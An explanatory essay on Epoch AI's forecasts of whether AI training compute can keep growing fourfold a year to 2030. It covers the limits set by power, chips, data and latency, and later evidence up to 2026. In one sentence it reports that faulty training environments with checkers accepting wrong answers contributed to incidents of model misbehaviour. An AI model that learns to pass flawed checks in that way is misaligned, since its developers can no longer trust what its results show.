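*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024 by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the largest AI training run could use in 2030. The compute used by the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth would multiply this by about 4,100, giving 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text.

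Sevilla and colleagues examined whether any physical limit would stop the growth of training runs before 2030. They estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow in 2030 if the other three did not exist. They measured chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Limit | What one training run could have | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
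| Power, on one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, spread over many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | At most nine months for steps that must run in order | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI gave each range an 80% chance of containing the true value, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips. The limit set by data was the least certain, with the top of its range more than 3,000 times the bottom.

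Picking the lowest of several best guesses leads to an overestimate. To limit this, Sevilla and colleagues ran a simulation that draws every input at random and correlates the inputs that would probably move together. For example, they set the correlation between the growth rates of data-centre power and chip production at 0.5, because an industry that invests heavily in one will probably invest heavily in the other.

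### The power one run would need

The power estimate starts from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. Each H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster therefore needed about 27 megawatts (MW).

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. With the same chips, number format and schedule it would need 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations. Sevilla and colleagues expected three changes to bring this down. Chips had been getting 28% more energy-efficient each year, which they counted as a factor of four by 2030. Developers were switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 do twice as many operations per second. Training runs had also been getting 20%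 longer each year, a factor of three by 2030. Hence:

4 × 2 × 3 = 24

135 GW ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

A training run that lasts three times as long draws a third of the power but uses the same amount of energy. Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days, so the estimate implies a run of about seven months. Companies may not choose to train for that long, because competitors would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. If developers keep to 72 days, the reduction in power shrinks from 24-fold to eightfold and the run needs 17 GW.

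### The power one company could get

Few single sites could supply 6 GW. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres with a combined peak capacity of about 5 GW, and local utilities' plans implied perhaps 10 GW by 2030. The upper end of the single-campus range was 5 GW, based on reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a campus of that size. Even at 5 GW, a training run would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

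A company could instead split one training run between data centres in several regions. Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much power it could gather that way by starting with the capacity of all American data centres and narrowing it down.

| Step | GW |
|---|---|
| Average draw of US data centres in 2024 | 20 |
| Rated capacity, if sites draw about half of it on average | 40 |
| Rated capacity in 2030, after growth of 15% a year | 90 |
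| Capacity that uses other than AI will need by then | 60 |
| Capacity left for AI | 30 |
| Share of the best-supplied company, about a third | 10 |
| Part of that share in one training run, 80% | 8 |

The estimate of 8 GW is very sensitive to how fast American data centres grow, because AI gets only the power left after other uses take 60 GW. If data centres grow by 10% a year instead of 15%, they reach 71 GW in 2030. That leaves 11 GW for AI, of which the largest run gets about 3 GW, half of the 6 GW required. With growth of 20% a year, the largest run gets about 16 GW, well over double the requirement. Sevilla and colleagues thought anything from 10% to 30% was achievable, which explains much of the spread from 2 to 45 GW.

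On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the range that power allows for training across many sites is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of run that the trend requires. Based on power alone, the trend therefore has about an even chance of continuing, or slightly better, which is hard to reconcile with the study's opening statement that such a run is "very likely" to be possible.

Epoch AI's power estimate uses cautious inputs. The growth rates come from utilities and banks that were forecasting what would happen, and faster growth might be possible if somebody paid for it. The estimate also covers only the United States, whereas the chip ceiling covers worldwide production. A developer short of power could build in the Gulf.

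More power looked affordable. An H100 cost about $30,000 and drew 1.7 kilowatts, or roughly $17,000 per kilowatt. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Building and running a plant with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. Sevilla and colleagues expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because computation was getting cheaper faster than it was getting more energy-efficient. They estimated that a company could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead.

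That last estimate is now badly out of date. Epoch AI assumed that builders could put up a gas plant in under two years, but by 2026 the wait for the turbine alone was more than twice as long. Turbine prices had also risen close to what the study assumed for a plant with carbon capture, though the extra power still costs little compared with the chips.

### Chips

The chip ceiling starts from the number of processors that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and a large run achieves perhaps 40% of that. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so:

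16 million chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A single company might obtain a fifth of the world's chips, so the world would need 80 to 100 million H100-equivalents. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship at most 2 million H100s in 2024.

Compound growth in chip supply would close most of the gap. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that factories would make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster. New capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, would then grow 1.9-fold (1.3 × 1.44) to 2.9-fold (2 × 1.44) a year. Chips from earlier years would stay in use and add to the total.

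The supply of silicon wafers hardly affected the result. One wafer yields 28 working H100 dies, so 2 million H100s require about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of what TSMC's 5-nanometre production lines could process in a year. Those lines could handle even fast growth in AI chip production for some time. The study set no separate limit for EUV machines.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on chip supply. TSMC's main packaging process handled 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023. The company was on course to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a month by December 2024 and planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Estimates of annual HBM growth ranged from 45% for volume to 60% for demand. Neither packaging nor HBM production is easy to expand quickly. A packaging plant, for example, needs complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff.

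In the median estimate, one company could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single run and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times what the trend requires. The earlier figure, also 100 million, was the total world supply needed for a smaller run. If TSMC gave all of its most advanced production to AI chips, and packaging and memory kept up, the ceiling would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

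### The latency limit

Some of the work in training has to happen in order, however many chips a developer buys. A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Training feeds text through the layers in batches and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after every batch. The next batch needs the adjusted parameters, so the batches must run one after another, and each takes some minimum amount of time.

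Inside a server with eight chips, one matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and the chips need another 9.2 microseconds to exchange results, for a total of 13.7. Each layer requires four multiplications in the forward pass, and Sevilla and colleagues count another four in the backward pass. The minimum time for one layer and one batch is therefore 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds, which they rounded up to 120.

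Epoch AI then estimated how large a model could finish training in nine months. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured maximum for GPT-4, and applied the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, under which a developer gets the most from a compute budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 700 trillion parameters would then need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. Nine months leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for a model with roughly 850 layers. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

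Communication between servers is slower. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, each multiplication would take at least 50 microseconds and each layer 400 microseconds, which lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would raise this ceiling by reducing the number of steps, but beyond a critical size they add little to what the model learns. Sevilla and colleagues guessed that this critical size grows with the model and based their final range on that guess. Even the lower end of the range is 15 times the size of the trend run, so latency is not a near-term constraint.

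The same reasoning applies to whether distant data centres can share a run. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking the main American hubs. The sites would have to exchange updates after each batch, which takes two trips round the loop, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The capacity of the links is a tighter limit. With a single 2024 network switch at each site, sharing one update to a 16-trillion-parameter model would take five seconds, and the largest possible run would be only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More and better switches would raise this to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and extra fibre costs little compared with hundreds of billions of dollars of chips. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it did not disclose how far apart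 they were.

### How the estimates have held up

A year later, Epoch AI re-estimated how much power the largest training runs would need, working with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the largest runs at 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and more than 4 GW in 2030. Epoch AI gave the full range for 2030 as 4 to 16 GW.

The method resembles the 6 GW calculation but uses yearly rates. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, hardware becomes 33% to 52% more efficient, and runs get 10% to 20% longer. Dividing compute growth by the lowest rates for efficiency and run length gives the fastest growth in power, 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.1) ≈ 2.9-fold a year. The slowest case continues the historical rate of 2.2-fold a year. Over five years, the difference between these rates compounds to a factor of four, which produces the range of 4 to 16 GW.

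The original estimate of 6 GW is near the bottom of the new range of 4 to 16 GW, partly because the new calculation no longer relied on runs getting 20% longer every year, as many already exceeded 100 days. Only the demand estimate was revised. Epoch AI noted that it had not modelled supply limits in detail and that the upper end might not be achievable, so the new range overlaps with the supply range of 2 to 45 GW but can't confirm it.

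Total capacity has grown much faster than the 2024 study assumed. The study projected that American AI data centres would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, reaching 6.5 GW by the end of 2025 and about 30 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI capacity worldwide had reached about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as the work with EPRI assumed, the country had about 15 GW.

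Part of the gap may come from how Epoch AI calculated the newer figure. It multiplied the power of the AI chips sold by 2.5 to include networking, cooling and everything else in the building. This gives the capacity the chips would need, though some may not have been installed yet. Even so, later projections have moved in the same direction. The work with EPRI projected more than 50 GW of American AI capacity by 2030, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculated that it could reach 100 GW if the trend continues.

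The largest sites are also roughly on schedule. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity in a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year), and the record for computing capacity every seven months (3.3-fold a year). The growth in computing capacity falls short of the fourfold annual growth in training compute, but runs that get 20% longer each year would close almost the whole gap (3.3 × 1.2 ≈ 4).

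The site record and the 6 GW estimate are not directly comparable, because the record counts only the power of the computing equipment and the estimate includes cooling. Epoch AI (2026) cautions that a facility doesn't always run at full capacity and that one building may host many jobs besides a training run. Based on a separate trend in AI supercomputers, Epoch AI expected the largest machine in 2030 to need 9 GW. The 5 GW campus rumoured in 2024 has become a group of sites. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026 and six more American sites under construction, with more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

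The study correctly identified memory and packaging as bottlenecks in chip production. Both were still short in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply, even though supply expanded quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 106,000 in 2026, or roughly 77% a year, well above the planned 60%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that new AI computing capacity was 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2024, near the top of the range of 1.9 to 2.9 that the 2024 assumptions imply.

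The weakest assumption now seems to be that a company would put 80% of its chips into one run. The work with EPRI found that AI power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at the three developers Epoch AI examined, including OpenAI. If the largest run got a third of a company's capacity instead of 80%, the 8 GW in the 2024 calculation would fall to 3.3 GW. The larger run remains possible because a company could pause its other work for a few months, but this would be expensive because that work includes serving paying customers.

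### Power or chips?

Many people who study the American grid agree with the 2024 ranking. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years for electricity in Northern Virginia. It treats access to advanced chips as a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already have. *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026) also calls electricity a bottleneck that American data centres have already hit.

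In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal. The 2024 study had ranked power first among the constraints but added that it might be easier to expand than chip production, since the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States has added generating capacity on a large scale before.

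Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. American generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, so the lack of growth is weak evidence of how much suppliers could expand if demand rose. As an example of how quickly power can be added, Ostrovsky cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. Data centres could also partly shut down when the grid is busiest. If they gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption this way, the existing grid would have room for another 76 GW, though Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

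People who work on grids reply that this argument concerns the wrong quantity. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, accepts that America has enough electricity for its data centres but says the problem is getting it to them. A company can't simply pay to skip the queue for a grid connection. Ostrovsky agrees that connections have held companies back, which is why they turned to on-site gas plants. Whether on-site gas can work for everyone is still disputed, and xAI's 140 MW doesn't settle this because it shows only what a single buyer can do.

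On balance, chips looked like the binding constraint worldwide in 2026, while power was binding in particular places, above all Northern Virginia. If power were the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, chips should be piling up in warehouses. CSIS suggests that some are, but the cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and paid use in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Evidence from one company is thin. It is more telling that companies competed hard for memory and packaging in 2026, since they would have little reason to do so for chips they could not switch on. Power could still become the tighter limit worldwide before 2030, because packaging capacity can double in a year, while a transmission line takes longer than that to build.

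Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, expects the danger to come later. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, starts from the projected rise in American AI capacity from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold rise by 2035 would bring it to 500 GW, which would use about 4,400 TWh a year if run continuously. That is more than the United States generated in 2023. Few people expect that much growth, but her point about timing holds even for a fraction of it, because power stations and lines for the early 2030s need investment now.

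### Longer waits and a larger share

Epoch AI has also argued that growth in compute will slow, regardless of any single shortage, because larger expansions take longer. A developer that needs a few thousand chips can rent them almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one to two years. Once the computing equipment needed reaches around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait.

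Longer waits slow growth because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with the longer waits Epoch AI expected it to do so around 2035. Training runs could avoid the slowdown for a year or two if companies moved chips to them from other work.

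The argument has several weak points that its authors acknowledge. Investors might learn to judge returns without waiting for a product, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money to build. Epoch AI (2025) also found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, faster than the estimate of two to three years for the largest sites. Spending has not slowed yet either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Faster construction does not shorten the wait for a new chip factory, though, so the effect may still come, but later than predicted.

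Training and serving users now compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with freely available weights. The estimate accounts for the time chips spend calculating and moving data to and from memory, and the researchers adjusted it to match 111 real tests.

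Supply was 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million for the long requests typical of coding agents, because the model has to process far more text for each token it writes. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's traffic and an estimate for all providers.

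For long requests, the upper estimate of demand already exceeds supply. For short ones, supply is five times the upper estimate, and demand at those growth rates would catch up in about a year and a half. The demand figures are rough because they mix large and small models, and a smaller model can often do work that needed a large one a year earlier. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in 2026, which is consistent with a shortage. In a shortage, a developer loses more revenue for every chip it reserves for training, which makes the 80% share assumed in 2024 even less likely.

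Leading developers can still grow faster than the total supply of AI compute for a while, because they use only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, but its AI laboratory probably used less than half of that. The 2024 study had assumed that the leading company would hold about a third of the total.

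Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third annually, passing 40% by mid-2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. They could keep up fourfold growth for most of the decade even if chip production grew more slowly, provided they could outbid everyone else. After that they could grow no faster than the total, and continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

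## Forecasts that AI would run out of training data

Epoch AI's 2030 study gave a wider range for data than for any other limit. Its estimate built on an earlier forecast by some of the same researchers. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked when a single training run would need all the useful text that people have put on the public internet.

The first version of "Will we run out of data?", from November 2022, treated books, news articles, scientific papers and similar writing as a separate high-quality stock and predicted that developers would use it up before 2026. It predicted that lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. The June 2024 revision has only one stock of text and gives a median date of 2028 for when developers would use it up, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

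Two experimental results from 2023 explain much of the change. One team found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on curated collections, which greatly increased the amount of text considered good enough. Another found that developers can train a model on the same text several times with little loss of quality.

### Counting the text

The calculation starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can find. Judging by Google's index, there are about 250 billion of them. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Hence:

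250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range instead of a single value, and their simulation produced a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion. Their second estimate, based on how much internet users write, was 3.1 quadrillion tokens, but it includes private posts and other pages that search engines can't reach.

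The revision assumes that developers can use only 10% to 40% of the web without harming the model, because much of it is junk. Repeating data, however, multiplies the useful stock by up to five. The two adjustments nearly cancel out. If a developer keeps a quarter of the 510 trillion tokens and each token counts three times, the effective stock is about 380 trillion, close to the 400 trillion that the paper projects for 2028.

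The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in just over four years, hence the 2028 date. The paper's forecast gives equal weight to this trend and to a projection based on how much compute developers will have. That projection follows the trend until about 2030 and then slows down.

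If twice as much text were available, developers would run out less than ten months later, so the date depends mostly on whether the amount of text they want keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 each year.

### From tokens to FLOP

A stock of text becomes a ceiling on compute through the two rules used for the latency limit, 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters is then the number of tokens divided by 20, so:

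training FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

With 400 trillion tokens, this gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI examined for 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock. With public text alone, a lack of data would therefore have stopped the trend before power or chips did, based on Epoch AI's central estimates for those two constraints.

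This ceiling is softer than a shortage of chips. A developer can always spend more compute on the same text by training a bigger model, but with diminishing returns. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data and compute. One common form of the law is:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

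N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments, including E, the error that no model could remove. If D stops growing, the last term stays the same however large the model gets.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also a choice, and developers often exceed it by training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this practice would make the shortage arrive a year earlier, at a training run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

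Epoch AI's 2024 study raised the estimated limit on training data by including images and video. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. A model available at the time encoded an image as 1,024 tokens, but more efficient methods used as few as 32, which Epoch AI converted to the equivalent of 22 text tokens. At 22 tokens for each image and each second of video, the total is 440 trillion tokens. Audio would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion more.

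According to the study, images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would allow training runs ten times larger. Its central figures support an increase of only about 3.5 times. Adding 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion tokens of text almost doubles the stock, and the possible size of a run grows with the square of the stock.

The top of the range takes high values for nearly everything. Two quadrillion tokens of text and four quadrillion of images and video double by 2030, filtering removes 80%, and the developer goes through the remainder ten times:

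(2 + 4) × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion tokens

That would be enough for about 2 × 10³² FLOP by the formula above. The bottom of the range, 6 × 10²⁸, corresponds to 450 trillion tokens. The range is this wide mostly because compute grows with the square of the data, so a 50-fold uncertainty about data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. Epoch AI left AI-written text out of these estimates because the evidence was mixed.

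### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, while varying how often each one saw the same text. Up to four passes were almost as good as having four times as much new text. After that, each extra pass taught the models less. The fitted formula is:

value = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

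Here r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and the result is the equivalent amount of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, ten passes 7.8 times, and forty passes about 15 times. More passes can never raise this above 16.4 times. Mixing in computer code helped about as much as repetition did, even for models meant to handle ordinary language.

Later work suggests that the data limit depends partly on training technique. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. The usual approach of repeating the data and adding parameters eventually made the models memorise the text. The researchers countered this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than normal, then combined several separately trained models. They estimated that the best combination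 needed about a fifth as much data as the usual approach.

A fivefold saving at the scale of the whole web would raise the compute ceiling about 25-fold. But 200 million tokens is only about half a millionth of the effective stock, and a saving found at that scale may shrink in larger runs. Repeating data is the best understood of the ways around the data limit, but it also has the clearest upper bound. The 2024 forecast already counts most of what ordinary repetition can contribute.

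### Text written by models

Volume is not an obstacle to training on AI-generated text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Quality is the harder problem with model-generated data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because each model slightly underrepresented what was rare in its training data. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with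 a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

After the first round, the experiment discarded nearly all the human-written text, which no developer has a reason to do. Keeping even 10% of the original text made the damage much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, repeated the test but added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, and the collapse did not occur. They used a simple statistical model to explain why. When new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times as much as one. When data accumulates, the error each generation adds shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

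Synthetic data can still harm a model even when the error it causes is bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that in some statistical models even 1% of synthetic data can stop further data from helping. The most useful evidence on real language models comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 of them. Training only on web pages that a model had rephrased was no better than training on ordinary web pages. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did worse, in the pattern that theories of model collapse predict.

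Rephrasing produces more training data from human text, but developers still need the human text. They already use model-produced text on a large scale. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, some of which earlier Qwen models had written or extracted from scanned documents.

Synthetic text also costs compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who trains a model with 10 times as much compute as the older model that writes its data. The new model has √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, but the older model must reason step by step to write well enough, which multiplies its cost by about 10. Per token, and relative to the size of the older model:

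writing = 2 × 10 = 20

training = 6 × 3.2 ≈ 19

The method roughly doubles the total compute a developer needs. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a delay of about six months, which is small compared with being held back by a fixed stock of data. If the method works, the main constraint shifts from data to chips and power. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, since nobody had then shown that such a method works for training a leading model from scratch.

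### Answers a computer can check

A program can test whether code runs or a sum is right, so a model can learn coding and arithmetic from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The developer needs problems and a reliable checker, but no human-written solutions.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave the clearest public demonstration in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025). The company took a model that had finished pretraining, the first stage of learning to predict text, and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and code. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

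Larger developers show the same pattern. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and compared loss with a general capability score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
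| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were about equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored well below o3. These comparisons are strong evidence that a developer can make large gains without a better supply of text, though they aren't controlled experiments, because the models differ in other ways, including how long they reason before answering.

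It is less clear how far those gains spread. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training and found that the original model could solve more of the problems if it had hundreds of attempts at each. On that view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already occasionally do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at around the time developers adopted reasoning models. The exception was unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions.

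The method also has a supply problem, because somebody has to build the tasks. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company thinks faulty ones contributed to recent incidents of misbehaviour. A checker that accepts wrong answers trains the model to produce them, whereas a bad web page among trillions of tokens does little harm.

### The forecast in late 2026

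The date forecast in the first version has passed without a visible crisis. Developers used training sets larger than most of its estimates of the stock of high-quality text, and kept improving their models with filtered web text. The distinction between high-quality and ordinary text mattered less than the forecast assumed. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times the 15 trillion that Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier, which matches the annual growth rate in the revised paper.

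The second version is harder to test, because its median date is two years away and the leading developers rarely disclose how much text they use. Compute figures allow an indirect check. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such a run needs at most 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, 41 trillion at 100, and about 90 trillion at 500, a ratio that some recent models approach. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the effective stock.

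At least one leading company is probably far from using up the public text available for training. Demand for text grew more slowly than expected because developers found other uses for their compute, and this, rather than any growth in the stock of text, explains why so much is left. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving a model. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's processors for three months.

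The flat part of OpenAI's loss curve could easily have been mistaken for a sign that training data was running out. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, of the company's models on a fixed body of text that they did not train on. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 in 2023. If the figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻⁰·⁹¹, or 40%. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better almost three years later.

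Loss then began to fall much faster, and a later model reached 0.76, a typical probability of 47%. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A power law with steadily growing compute would predict a gradual slowdown instead.

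OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the accumulated improvements at once. Both explanations imply that something other than the supply of text was holding OpenAI back. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes the curve as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

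The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, however, which is a serious limitation for the data forecast. Synthetic data works best for code, because a program can check the code. A developer that put more code into its training mixture would see this loss fall even if its models got no better at predicting novels or news. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later models would also predict it more easily. And OpenAI doesn't say how many tokens any of the models trained on, so it's impossible to tell from the curve whether the improvement came from new text, repeated text or better methods.

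Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on the same test, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains are therefore probably not peculiar to OpenAI's training mixture. This evidence is limited, however, because Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest public host of computer code, and so also has plenty of code.

The acceleration in OpenAI's loss also does not appear in two broad indexes of capability, and METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The record shows at most that data had not stopped progress in predicting code by late 2026, which is enough to reject the claim that progress from pretraining had already stopped in general. It is weak evidence about 2028, and if developers have now resumed scaling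 up pretraining, their demand for text may start catching up with the forecast again.

### Data that developers can't get

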